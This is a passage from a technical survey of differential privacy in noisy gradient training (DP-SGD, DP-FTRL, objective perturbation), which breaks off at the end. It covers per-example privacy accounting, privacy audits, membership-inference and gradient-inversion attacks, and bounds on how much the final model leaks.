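Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derive a simple limit for one shuffled epoch of M steps. If σ is below 1/√(2·ln M), an attacker who sees all the noisy gradients can achieve a difference between true-positive and false-positive rates of at least

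½·(1 − 1/√(4π·ln M)).

For 10,000 steps, any σ below 0.23 therefore allows a difference of at least 45%. The attacker only needs to look at the largest of the M measurements. The largest of M noise values is typically around σ·√(2·ln M), and when σ is below the threshold, the example's contribution tends to exceed that value. Adding steps lowers the threshold very little, and it is still 0.16 for 100 million steps. A similar limit applies to Poisson sampling, up to a constant factor.

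Ertan and van Dijk also describe newer methods that are easier to implement than Poisson sampling and have similar guarantees. Balls-and-bins sampling, for example, assigns each example independently to one random step in the epoch. Batch sizes vary, so one example doesn't displace another.

### When the batch size affects the noise

Dividing the noisy sum by the actual number of examples in the batch creates another leak. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* analyses this for single steps and finds that the leak grows with the number of parameters. The division changes the size of the noise in every coordinate, so a model with more parameters gives the attacker more samples for measuring that size.

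In a full-batch step on 1,000 examples, removing one example changes the divisor from 1,000 to 999, which makes the noise 0.1% larger. An attacker who knows the other examples can measure the noise's standard deviation to within about 0.02% from 11 million coordinates, enough to detect this change however large σ is. The usual composition rules then start from an incorrect per-step guarantee. Random batch sizes hide some of this difference, but the paper's audits of four implementations on small datasets still found more leakage than the standard analysis allows.

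### Noise that cancels across steps

When the noise at each step is independent, it accumulates in the model during training. After t steps with a constant learning rate, the sum of the gradients contains noise with standard deviation √t·σC. DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) reduces this accumulated noise by correlating the noise across steps.

One version arranges the steps in a binary tree. It adds separate noise to the gradient of each step and to the sum of each block of two, four, eight and more steps. The running total after step 1 has noise z₁. The total after step 2 is the sum of the first block of two, which has its own noise z₁₂. The gradient that moves the model from the first total to the second therefore has noise z₁₂ − z₁, so the second step removes the noise that the first one added.

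Suppose training takes 1,024 steps and uses each example once. An example then contributes to 11 blocks, one of each size 1, 2, 4, ..., 1,024, which gives μ = √11/σ. To match the guarantee of independent noise, the trainer must make σ about 3.3 times larger. But any running total is the sum of at most ten blocks, so its noise is at most 10.5 times that of a single independent step, whereas with independent noise this factor would reach 32.

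An attacker can add the first gradient to the second and remove z₁, so the privacy analysis has to cover the whole transcript at once. In general, let v list an example's contributions at each step, in units of C and along one fixed direction, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise across steps. Then

μ² = vᵀ·Σ⁻¹·v.

*An Improved Private Mechanism for Small Databases* (2015) uses this quantity to set the noise for a group of correlated releases. When the noise is independent and an example contributes 1 at every step, the quantity equals T/σ², which matches the exact rule.

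Whether correlated noise helps depends on how often training uses an example. Suppose training has two steps, and the second subtracts half of the first step's noise. The variance of the noise in the final total falls from 2σ² to 1.25σ². For an example used only in the first step, μ² rises from 1/σ² to 1.25/σ². Increasing σ enough to restore the original guarantee still leaves 22% less noise variance in the total than with independent noise.

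For an example used in both steps, μ² rises from 2/σ² to 3.25/σ². Adding enough noise to restore the guarantee makes the variance of the final total slightly larger than with independent noise. If the example's gradient points the same way at every step, no other correlation gives a less noisy total than independent noise under the same guarantee. Such an example adds T times its gradient to the total, so an attacker can look for it there, and less noise in the total makes it easier to find.

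### Audits that see every step

Composition theorems give upper bounds on leakage. To see how close real leakage comes to these bounds, researchers run privacy audits, which attack the training algorithm and turn the attack's success into a lower bound on ε. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) credits Nasr and colleagues (2021) with the first tight audit of DP-SGD by an observer of the training process. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model to the attacker's measurements, but the exact analysis covered only a single step without random batches, and the audit needed thousands of training runs.

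More recent audits need only one run because they test many artificial examples, called canaries, at once. Agrawal and colleagues give each canary a gradient of full length C along a single coordinate and include only some of the canaries in the training data. For every canary, included or not, they add up that canary's coordinate of the noisy gradients over all steps. The totals form two bell curves, one for the included canaries and one for those left out. They estimate ε from the distance between the curves, then lower the estimate to allow for the limited number of canaries.

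They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with q = 8.2%, σ = 2.6 and 5,000 canaries. Composition gives an upper bound of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the audit found a lower bound of 6.7 with 95% confidence. Two earlier one-run methods, which reduce each canary's total to a yes-or-no guess, reached only 3.3 and 4.7. At least some of the gap between 6.7 and 8 comes from the allowance for statistical error, so the true leakage may be closer to 8.

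Agrawal and colleagues also introduced deliberate errors while still claiming ε = 8.

| Training run | True ε | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many steps | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| Half the noise | 22.0 | 15.8 |

The audit detected all three errors. The pattern agrees with μ ≈ q·√T/σ, in which doubling the number of steps T raises μ by only 41%, while doubling q or halving σ doubles μ.

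The method also works for DP-FTRL, where the audit weights each release by how strongly the canary affects it. Its lower bounds were higher than those from an older audit that kept only the highest score from any step, which suggests that much of the evidence is spread across the transcript.

These results show that composition is nearly tight for examples whose gradients have length C at every training step that uses them. The canaries are designed to have such gradients, but an ordinary photograph's gradient may be much shorter, especially once the model has learned to classify it.

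## Does every step leak equally about every example?

Composition treats every clipped gradient as if it had the full length C, but the same noise hides a shorter gradient better. The total from composition is therefore an upper bound on the leakage about any example, and the actual leakage about a particular example may be much less.

### Why some gradients shrink and others stay large

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error for a label (the derivative of the loss with respect to that label's output) is the label's probability, minus 1 if it is the label recorded in the data. An untrained model with ten labels gives each a probability of about 0.1, so the errors are about −0.9 for the recorded label and 0.1 for the others. Once the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99, the errors are about 90 times smaller. The example's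 gradient is these errors multiplied by the outputs' derivatives with respect to the parameters, so it usually shrinks too.

The gradient of a mislabelled example, by contrast, stays large until the model memorises the example, if it ever does. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", a model that is learning to recognise cats comes to give "dog" a probability of perhaps 0.01, and the error for that label grows in size from −0.9 to −0.99. Outliers show a milder form of this effect. The model can learn to classify a typical car from thousands of other cars, but few other examples help it classify a very unusual one.

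Clipping removes some of this variation. If an example's gradient shrinks from 15C to 2C, its clipped length is C both times and its privacy loss does not change. The privacy loss starts to fall only when the gradient is shorter than C.

### Adding up one example's own gradients

Assume that the trainer uses the full dataset at every step, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the sum of the clipped gradients, and releases every noisy gradient. If ḡ_t is the example's clipped gradient at step t, an attacker who knows all the other examples gets a separation of ‖ḡ_t‖/s from that step. Over T steps the separations combine as

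μ² = Σ ‖ḡ_t‖² / s², summing over t = 1, …, T.

When ‖ḡ_t‖ = C and s = σC at every step, this sum equals its worst-case value, T/σ². *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) uses the same sum, but with each step's term written as the Rényi divergence of order α, which is α‖ḡ_t‖²/(2s²).

If an example's gradient halves in length at every step, its squared lengths are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, as fractions of the first. Their sum stays below 4/3 however long training runs. If the first gradient has length C and σ = 10, μ rises from 0.1 after one step to about 0.115 at most, while the worst-case μ reaches 10 after 10,000 steps.

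Total leakage may grow without limit even if the gradient shrinks towards zero. The table gives the total leakage as a multiple of the first step's leakage.

| Gradient length at step t, relative to the first | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/√t | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| 1/t | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Halving each step | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

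In the second row, the privacy loss per step falls toward zero, but the total grows without limit. Steady halving is also unlikely in private training, because fresh noise keeps moving the model and the gradients usually level off above zero.

### A budget for each example

These calculations treat the gradient lengths as known in advance. In real training, the lengths depend on the current model, which depends on the noise in earlier releases. The sum of the observed lengths is therefore random, but the standard composition theorems require fixed numbers.

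Feldman and Zrnic prove that a separate privacy filter for each example solves this problem. Each example starts with the same budget B for the total squared length of its clipped gradients. At every step, the trainer clips the example's gradient to length C or to the square root of the example's remaining budget, whichever is smaller. An example that has used up its budget contributes nothing further.

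With a budget of B = 100C², an example whose gradient always has length C takes part in 100 steps, and one whose gradient always has length C/2 takes part in 400. An example whose gradient length starts at C and halves at each step never uses up its budget. All three have the same privacy guarantee as 100 steps with gradients of length C, however many steps the trainer runs or releases.

Whether an example stays in training must depend only on its own gradients and the released models. If it also depended on the other examples, removing one example could change which others stay in training, and later gradients could reveal that change.

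On MNIST with well-chosen settings and ε = 0.3, Feldman and Zrnic found that letting examples use up their remaining budget raised test accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6%. With a clipping length 1.5 times the best value, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.3%. They suggest that tuning already picks a clipping length at which the hard examples use up their budgets, so few useful examples have any budget left.

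### How much examples differ in practice

In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) computed a separate ε for each training example in ordinary DP-SGD, with random batches and every intermediate model released. Measuring every example's gradient at every step would be too slow, so they measured the gradient lengths three times per epoch and used each value until the next measurement. In a check on 1,000 examples, even less frequent measurements gave estimates that correlated almost perfectly with the exact values.

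| Dataset | 10th percentile of ε | Median | 90th percentile | Worst-case ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

On MNIST, which is easy to learn, only about 3% of examples reached the worst-case value. On CIFAR-10 about 35% did, and the median example was not far below it. The clipping length, C, also matters a good deal. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, nearly 70% of examples reached the worst-case value when C was a tenth of the median gradient length at initialisation, compared with about 2% when C was 1.5 times that median.

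Examples with a higher final training loss had a higher ε. The average ε was also 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. To test whether such differences matter to an attacker, Yu and colleagues ran a simple membership attack on models trained without privacy protection. It was right 79.7% of the time for cats and 61.4% for ships, compared with 50% for guessing. Against the DP-SGD models, the attack did little better than guessing for any class, so it could not confirm the differences there.

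These individual values are more useful as a measure of how much evidence the gradients along one training run could provide, because they are not ordinary privacy guarantees. Yu and colleagues' definition applies only to outcomes in which every model before the last exactly matches the observed one. With Gaussian noise, any exact sequence of models has probability zero, so the differential privacy inequality holds for it whatever ε is.

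### Why individual values are private

An example's ε depends on its data, so publishing that ε can reveal private data. Suppose a linear model without a bias term starts at zero, and a record has features of known length 1 and a private target of 10. The first gradient then has length 10. The trainer clips at 20 and adds noise with standard deviation 50, which hides the target well. But suppose the trainer also publishes a measure of the record's individual privacy loss, 10²/50² = 0.04. Because this value has no noise added, anyone who knows the noise level can multiply it by 50² and take the square root to get 10, which is the target up to its sign.

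Yu and colleagues describe two safer options. The trainer can tell each person only their own value. Because that value can be computed from the person's record and the released models, sharing it is post-processing for everyone else in the dataset and adds no privacy loss for them. The trainer can also publish noisy statistics about the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues released the average and several percentiles this way, with a privacy loss of ε = 0.1 and a typical error of about 1%.

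### Examples with similar gradients

How easily an attacker can detect an example depends on the length of its gradient and on whether other examples have similar gradients. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 nearly identical pictures with the same gradient, and each enters a batch with probability 1%. A batch then contains 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. Even without added noise, one more such picture is hard to notice if the attacker does not know which others are in the batch. But if a picture's gradient points in a direction that no other gradient shares, an attacker can detect it from a single exact batch gradient.

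Random variation between batches hides the extra picture less well as more gradients are released. The extra picture raises the average number of such pictures per batch by 0.01. If the pictures' gradients stay the same, averaging about 100,000 batches reduces the random variation to that size.

Similarity gives no cover against an attacker who can subtract the rest of the batch from the noisy sum. The result is different if the trainer releases a noisy average. Adding an example with gradient g to a batch of b examples with average gradient m changes the average by

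(g − m)/(b + 1).

If g equals m, the average does not change at all, although the sum still changes by g.

In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) used this observation in the first analysis of full DP-SGD runs for specific pairs of datasets. The usual composition rule assumes the most revealing model possible at each step, even if training would almost never reach it. Their rule averages over the models that training does reach, with extra weight on the more revealing ones. For the sum that DP-SGD normally releases, their bound still depends on the length of the example's own gradient. Similarity to other examples lowers the bound only for other update rules, such as averaging.

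They estimated these averages by repeating training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A step's typical contribution fell relative to the worst case as training went on, and for some examples the resulting ε was more than ten times lower than the worst-case ε. Correctly classified examples had better protection than misclassified ones. They also found that larger batches can improve an example's privacy when the trainer releases each batch's average gradient, because these gradients become more alike across batches.

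Thudi and colleagues criticise Yu and colleagues for treating the intermediate models as fixed. Thudi and colleagues' own bound avoids this, but it applies only to an attacker choosing between two specific datasets, and they estimate its values from a limited number of training runs.

### Gradient uniqueness

Most models train without clipping or added noise, so their gradients have no ε to calculate. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a measure for this case. At each step, the gradient uniqueness of example j is

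u_j = g_jᵀ·S⁺·g_j, with S = Σ g_k·g_kᵀ, summing over all k ≠ j,

where g_j is the example's gradient and S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The matrix S describes how much the other examples' gradients vary in each direction. If S has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, an example with gradient (1, 0) has uniqueness 0.01 and one with gradient (0, 1) has uniqueness 1. Both gradients have the same length, but few others point in the second direction. The sign makes no difference, so (−1, 0) also scores 0.01.

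The measure comes from a bound on membership inference. A known pool of candidates exists, the trainer picks a random half of it, and the attacker wants to know whether example j was picked. Random batches supply the only noise. When batches are small compared with the pool, the derivation implies that one step reveals at most about

½·log₂[(1 + u_j)/√(1 + 2u_j)] bits,

and the bound for a whole run adds up these terms. Abdelghafar and colleagues summarise the result as a bound that increases with an example's total uniqueness over all steps. That is only roughly right. One step with uniqueness 1 contributes 0.10 bits, while two steps with uniqueness 0.5 contribute 0.085 bits together.

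The bound explicitly assumes that batch gradients have roughly the entropy of a Gaussian distribution and that every example's gradient is a linear combination of the other examples' gradients. The second assumption excludes the most exposed examples. If all other gradients lie along the first axis, a batch's gradient reveals whether the batch contains an example with gradient (0, 1), yet the pseudoinverse gives that example a uniqueness of zero. Training a network with 11 million parameters on 50,000 images will usually violate this assumption, because so few vectors in so many dimensions are rarely linear combinations of one another.

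The derivation also calculates the random variation at every step as if the current model revealed nothing about which candidates the trainer picked. An attacker who has learned about the other candidates from earlier steps faces less uncertainty, so the formula may understate how much later steps leak.

For large models, S is too big to invert, so Abdelghafar and colleagues keep only its diagonal. In experiments on three image datasets and one set of film reviews, a membership attack on the final model succeeded more often for examples with higher total uniqueness. Abdelghafar and colleagues also removed the most unique examples and trained again. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

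| Training on CIFAR-10 | Attack AUC | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.73 | 80.8% |
| Most unique 1% removed | 0.69 | 78.0% |
| Most unique 10% removed | 0.51 | 71.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 0.50 | 47.2% |

The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because Yu and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.8 with a network better suited to private training. Even if one attack has an AUC near 0.5, a stronger attack might succeed, and some individual examples might still be exposed. Yu and colleagues also warn that deleting some examples can worsen the privacy of those that remain. A fairly typical example may become an outlier once the more unusual ones are gone.

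### Gradient inversion early and late in training

Several of the attacks on exact gradients worked best near the start of training. Wang, Hugh and Li found in *More Than Enough Is Too Much* that some of this early success depends on unusual initial weights. The code for the original gradient-matching attack, DLG, and several of its successors draws these weights randomly from a wider range than PyTorch's default. When they ran DLG on single CIFAR-10 images with three random starting guesses, it succeeded for only some of the guesses, even with the wide range. With PyTorch's default weights the reconstructions were very noisy, and with a pre-trained model they were hardly recognisable.

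Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to shrinking gradients and conclude that late gradients carry very little information about the images. But an exact gradient's small size doesn't by itself show this, because an attacker can multiply the gradient by 1,000 without losing any information. Unlike DLG, an attack that compares gradients' directions doesn't depend on their size at all. If the trainer adds noise of a fixed size, however, rescaling doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise too.

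*Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to work throughout training. The attack first searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction as the released gradient, with extra weight on that gradient's nonzero entries. It then refines the image by also matching the size of each gradient entry, scaled so that a few large entries don't dominate.

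They tested the attack on exact gradients from a ResNet-18 at five stages of training, with one image per batch. On CIFAR-10, as test accuracy ranged from 12% to 95%, the attack's reconstructions averaged 33.0 dB, compared with 28.3 dB for the best older attack. In a separate test on untrained models, the attack reached 47.7 dB. Reconstruction therefore gets worse during training, but joining late does not protect a client. On larger photographs of faces, the average was only 14.4 dB, although some facial features remained visible in the reconstructions from the trained model.

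Zhu and colleagues used images that the model had not trained on, to represent a client who has just joined. Such images may have larger gradients than images the model has already fitted, so the experiment doesn't show how much a late gradient reveals about an image that the client has used many times. Each attack also used a single round, and its advantage over older attacks disappeared at batch sizes of 16 or more.

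In their tests of defences, clipping reduced reconstruction quality early in training but had little effect later, when most gradients were already shorter than the clipping limit. DP-SGD's noise does not shrink with the gradients, so it hides late gradients better than early ones. The protection depends on the noise level, and Zhu and colleagues still saw traces of faces at ε = 1,000.

### Why small contributions still count

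An attacker who can't reconstruct anything from a late gradient can still use it as evidence of membership. Suppose full-batch training with σ = 10 releases every noisy gradient, and one example's gradient has length C for the first 100 steps, then drops to 5% of C. After 100 steps, μ = 1, and the attacker's true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 38 percentage points.

Each later gradient moves the attacker's measurement by only 0.005 standard deviations and adds 1/400 as much to μ² as an early one. But 40,000 of these steps add as much to μ² as the first 100 did, which brings μ to 1.41 and the largest possible difference between the attacker's true and false positive rates to 52 percentage points. To reach that difference, the attacker must weight each measurement in proportion to the length of the candidate's gradient at that step. With equal weights, the noise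 from 40,000 weak measurements would obscure the stronger early evidence.

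## If only the final model is released, does leakage stop growing?

Someone who downloads a finished model sees only the combined effect of all the noisy gradients on its parameters, so they can't gather weak evidence from each of 40,000 gradients. By the post-processing theorem, the final model leaks no more than the full transcript of gradients. For many convex losses, it leaks much less, and the leakage levels off however long training runs. A convex loss is bowl-shaped or flat in every direction, with no separate valleys. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but deep networks do not.

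### One private number

Suppose the data consist of a single private number x and the loss is ½(θ − x)². Every step uses x and adds fresh Gaussian noise z_t with standard deviation s to the gradient, so

θ(t+1) = (1 − η)·θ(t) + η·(x + z_t).

An attacker knows η and the starting point, and wants to tell apart two values of x that differ by 1. With the transcript, the attacker can solve each update for x + z_t, which gives T independent measurements of x. If leakage is the squared signal divided by the noise variance, scaled so that releasing one step leaks 1, the transcript leaks T.

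For the final model, write a = 1 − η and apply the update rule T times:

θ(T) = a^T·θ(0) + η·Σ a^(T−1−t)·(x + z_t), summing over t = 0, …, T−1.

The weights on the measurements add up to 1 − a^T, so changing x by 1 moves the final model by 1 − a^T. The noise variance is s² times the sum of the squared weights, or η²s²·(1 − a^(2T))/(1 − a²). Dividing the squared signal by this variance, and then by the single-step value 1/s², gives

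(1 − a^T)²·(1 − a²) / (η²·(1 − a^(2T))) = ((2 − η)/η)·(1 − a^T)/(1 + a^T),

because 1 − a² = η(2 − η) and 1 − a^(2T) = (1 − a^T)(1 + a^T). At η = 0.1 the final model leaks

19·(1 − 0.9^T)/(1 + 0.9^T).

This is 1 after one step, about 9.2 after 10 steps and 19 after 100, and it never exceeds 19. With s = 10, the final model's μ stays below 0.44, so the attacker's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 17 percentage points.

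The final model leaks less because it averages the measurements unevenly. A measurement from 50 steps before the last has only 0.5% of the last one's weight. Someone with the transcript can weight all the measurements equally, which averages out more of the noise. A smaller learning rate makes the final model's weighting more even and raises the ceiling on leakage, to 199 at η = 0.01.

The answer depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss were linear, −xθ, its gradient would be −x everywhere, and the final model would be the starting point plus η times the plain sum of the measurements. It would then leak T, as much as the transcript does.

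### An example used once

For an example used in only one step, the privacy guarantee improves with every later step if the trainer releases only the final model, but stays the same if the trainer releases the transcript.

Suppose only the first of ten steps uses a particular number, and the other nine use other people's numbers. At η = 0.1, each later step shrinks that number's effect on the model by 10% and adds fresh noise. The final model then leaks 0.03 times as much about the number as a single release would. Even if the later steps did not shrink the effect, the noise from all ten steps would reduce the leakage to 0.1 times that of a single release.

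Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, prove a general version of this result. It requires steps that never move two models further apart. A gradient step has this property if the loss is convex and η is at most 2/M, where M limits how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. Suppose training makes one pass over n records, one per step, with noise of standard deviation s and gradients of length at most L. The Rényi divergence of order α for the record used at step t is then at most

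2αL² / (s²·(n + 1 − t)).

The last record used leaks the full amount for one noisy step, and the first leaks 1/n of that. The proof starts from the fact that replacing a record moves the model by at most 2ηL. It divides that distance equally among the k noise draws from the step that uses the record onwards. Leakage is proportional to the square of the distance a draw masks, so k draws that each mask 1/k of the distance leak k·(1/k)² = 1/k as much in total as one draw that masks all of it.

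The order of the records can be public, whereas random batches improve privacy only if their membership stays secret. The intermediate models must still be secret, so this gives no protection against a federated server that receives every update.

A trainer can also finish on public records, which need no protection. If the last 1,000 records are public, each private record leaks at most 1/1,001 as much as one noisy step, so the trainer can reduce the noise about 32-fold. Feldman and colleagues also show that n people can contribute to about n separate models while each leaking roughly as much as they would from one. For example, if 10,000 people contribute to 10,000 models, and the order rotates so that each person takes every position once, each person's total leakage is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8 noisy steps instead of 10,000.

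But if every step uses the same record, this argument gives no improvement over composition, because each step creates a new difference to hide. The bound again grows in proportion to T.

### Repeated use under strong convexity

A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some m > 0 in every direction. Adding the regularisation term (m/2)‖θ‖² to a convex loss makes it strongly convex. With a small enough learning rate, each step then multiplies the distance between two models by at most 1 − ηm, so the effects of old steps fade as they do in the one-number example, where m = 1.

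Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved that the leakage of the final model levels off for smooth, strongly convex losses when every step uses the full dataset. In units of one step's release, their bound is

(4/(ηm))·(1 − e^(−ηmT/2)).

For the one-number example at η = 0.1, the ceiling is 40, about twice the true value of 19. The bound exceeds T for runs of up to 31 steps, so composition gives the smaller bound for those runs. Both bounds are valid for the final model, so a trainer can always use the smaller one.

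*Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) extends the result to mini-batches. Extending the earlier bound directly gives a loose bound because it ignores the protection from steps that use other batches. In the paper's example, with 50 records in batches of two, η = 0.02 and m = 1, the direct extension bounds the leakage after 25 epochs in a fixed order at that of about 44 single releases, while composition bounds it at 25.

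Their improved bound accounts for the noise and shrinkage in the other batches' steps. In the same setting, it levels off at about 1.2 times the leakage of a single release for records in the last batch of each epoch, and 0.19 times for records in the first. Composition is still a reasonable choice if training converges within a few epochs, because its bound has little time to grow.

### The plateau on a bounded set

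Without strong convexity, a loss can be linear, and hiding the intermediate models may then not reduce leakage at all. In *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Altschuler and Talwar found that leakage still levels off if the trainer keeps the model inside a bounded convex set by moving it back to the nearest point in the set whenever a step takes it outside.

Let D be the set's diameter, L the maximum gradient length, and s the standard deviation of the noise added to each batch's average gradient. The losses must be convex and smooth, with η ≤ 2/M, and s must be large enough for one step to give reasonable privacy. For random batches, the Rényi divergence of order α is at most a constant times

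(αL²/(n²s²))·min{T, Dn/(Lη)}.

The bound grows at first as it would under composition, then stops growing after about Dn/(Lη) steps. One record in a batch of b moves the model by at most about ηL/b, and it is in the batch with probability b/n, so on average it moves the model by up to ηL/n per step. At that rate, moving the model from one side of the set to the other takes Dn/(Lη) steps. After that, the boundary prevents the difference from growing.

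The proof analyzes only the last R steps. The two runs' models are at most D apart when these steps begin, however much the runs differed earlier. Half of the noise variance is used to hide the record's influence during the R steps, with a privacy loss proportional to R·L²/n². The other half is used to hide the initial distance, with a privacy loss proportional to D²/(η²R). Increasing R raises the first loss and lowers the second, and the two balance when R is about Dn/(Lη).

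Altschuler and Talwar also construct a case in which the leakage does follow this curve. One record's loss pushes the model to the right along an interval, and every other record has zero loss. The final model is equally likely to be in either half of the interval without that record, but clearly more likely to be in the right half with it. The constant in this lower bound is only 10⁻⁷, so the result supports the shape of the curve much more strongly than the amount of leakage.

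At the plateau, the bound is proportional to

αLD/(nηs²).

Doubling the dataset or halving the diameter halves the ceiling, and halving the learning rate doubles it. Smaller steps add less noise to the model, so old differences take longer to disappear. If the learning rate falls during training, the ceiling keeps rising. With η_t = 1/√t, for instance, a run 100 times as long has a ceiling ten times as high.

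The plateau often comes too late to help. With n = 50,000, D = L = 1 and η = 0.1, it starts after 500,000 steps, or 1,000 epochs at a batch size of 100. The number of epochs is Db/(Lη), which grows with the batch size but doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With the constants from the proof, composition gives the smaller bound until T reaches Dn/(Lη).

*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) proves a similar plateau for training without gradients. Zeroth-order methods nudge the model back and forth along a random direction, measure how the loss changes, and use that change to decide how to move along the direction. This saves memory on large models. Trainers usually add noise only along the chosen direction, which leaves differences in other directions exposed in the final model. Chien and colleagues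 therefore also add a little noise in every direction.

For smooth convex losses, their bound stops growing after about

R·n·√d/(K·Δ)

steps, where R is the radius of the allowed set, d the number of parameters, K the number of directions per step and Δ the clipping limit. With d = 10,000, n = 50,000 and R = Δ, this is about five million steps for one direction per step, or 50,000 steps for 100 directions. Under composition, extra directions bring no privacy benefit at a fixed level of accuracy, but here they lower the ceiling.

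### Releasing several models or their average

A trainer may want to publish a few checkpoints, or the average of all the models, which is often more accurate than the final model. The table shows how much each choice leaks in the one-number example at η = 0.1, where every step uses x.

| Steps | Every model | Every tenth model | Average of all models | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
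| 100 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 918 | 996 | 19 |

Releasing only every tenth model barely reduces leakage, because ten steps are too few for the loss to erase much information. In long runs, the average of the models leaks almost as much as the full transcript because it gives nearly equal weight to every measurement except the last few. This weighting also makes the average a more accurate estimate of x.

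In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) derive formulas for the leakage from releasing the last model, several models or their average in regularised linear regression. Training makes one pass over the data, so each record is used once. They replace SGD with a continuous-time process whose models have Gaussian distributions, and compare these distributions for two neighbouring datasets. In a simulation with 1,500 records and 1,000 features, the last model's leakage rose and then levelled off.

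These formulas are approximations, not guarantees for SGD. Lin and colleagues prove that the two processes have nearly the same loss in high dimensions. The privacy calculation also requires the models' distributions to agree, which they only conjecture. Their process also treats variation among the other records as noise, but that variation gives no protection against an attacker who knows those records.

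When several models are released, they suggest ignoring any released before the step that uses the record, because those have the same distribution for both datasets. This understates the leakage, since an attacker can use the earlier models to subtract the noise that has already built up. Late in a long run of the one-number example, the model just after a record's only use leaks 0.19 times as much as a single release. Together with the model just before that use, it leaks as much as a single release.

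### Drawing the noise once

Objective perturbation adds noise to the loss instead of to each step. The trainer draws one Gaussian vector z and adds z·θ to the loss, so every gradient contains the same z. The classical privacy proofs cover only the exact minimum of the perturbed loss, which gradient descent approaches but generally does not reach.

Watkins and Arora (October 2026) proved in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* that this noise can also protect the model after a finite number of ordinary full-batch steps. Their theorem covers regularised models such as logistic regression if the features have limited length and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, with curvature that doesn't change too abruptly. Training must also start from a fixed public point and run for long enough.

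The one-number example shows why repeated use need not add leakage here. Starting from zero with the same noise z at every step, the final model is

θ(N) = (1 − a^N)·(x + z).

This is a rescaled copy of one noisy measurement, so it leaks exactly 1 for any number of steps N. With fresh noise, leakage was capped at 19, but the final model's noise variance was also 19 times smaller. At equal accuracy, the final model of a long run leaks the same amount under both methods.

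In the general proof, the gradient of the original loss at the final model is nearly −z, where z is the noise vector. Two neighbouring datasets can therefore produce the same final model with noise vectors that differ by little more than G, the largest change one record can make to the average gradient. A single Gaussian draw can hide a difference of that size. The proof also accounts for the two datasets' different curvature, which changes the probability density of the final model. Stopping after finitely many steps adds an error that shrinks exponentially with N.

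Watkins and Arora give an example with a million records, 10,000 features and noise of standard deviation 5G. After 1,500 steps, the final model has ε = 1 with δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the trainer instead drew fresh noise of this size at every step and released the transcript, μ could reach √1,500/5, or about 7.7. In this example, the theorem gives no guarantee for runs shorter than 1,319 steps, or 519 with a sharper calculation.

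The starting point must not depend on the noise z. If the one-number run starts at θ(0) = z and the noise enters with the opposite sign, its final model is a^N·z + (1 − a^N)·(x − z). With ten steps and η ≈ 0.067, a^N is ½, so the noise cancels and the trainer publishes exactly x/2.

The guarantee doesn't cover the path, because subtracting two gradients with the same noise cancels it. Even publishing the first updated model alongside the last can be enough. If training starts at zero, dividing the first model by −η gives ∇F(0) + z, where F is the original loss. At the last model, ∇F(θ(N)) + z is almost zero, so the attacker obtains

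∇F(0) − ∇F(θ(N))

almost exactly. For logistic regression, this difference depends on the private data. With fresh noise at every step, a leaked checkpoint weakens the guarantee at most to the composition bound for the whole transcript. With noise drawn once, a single leaked checkpoint can remove the protection almost entirely.

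## Does hiding the intermediate models help for neural networks?

Suppose an example adds the same vector, of the full clipped length C, to the gradient sum at every step, and nothing later in training shrinks or disturbs that contribution. With a constant learning rate, the final model contains the sum of T noisy measurements, as with the linear loss in the one-number example. In units of C, the example shifts this sum by T, and the noise has standard deviation σ√T. The separation is √T/σ, the same as for the whole transcript, so hiding the intermediate models does not reduce the leakage.

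A strongly convex loss prevents this because every step shrinks the traces of earlier steps. A neural network's loss may curve upwards in some directions, downwards in others and hardly at all in many more, so the proofs for convex losses don't apply. Much of the evidence for networks comes from audits that use only the final model, and from losses that researchers designed so that hiding the intermediate models wouldn't help.

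### Gradients chosen before training

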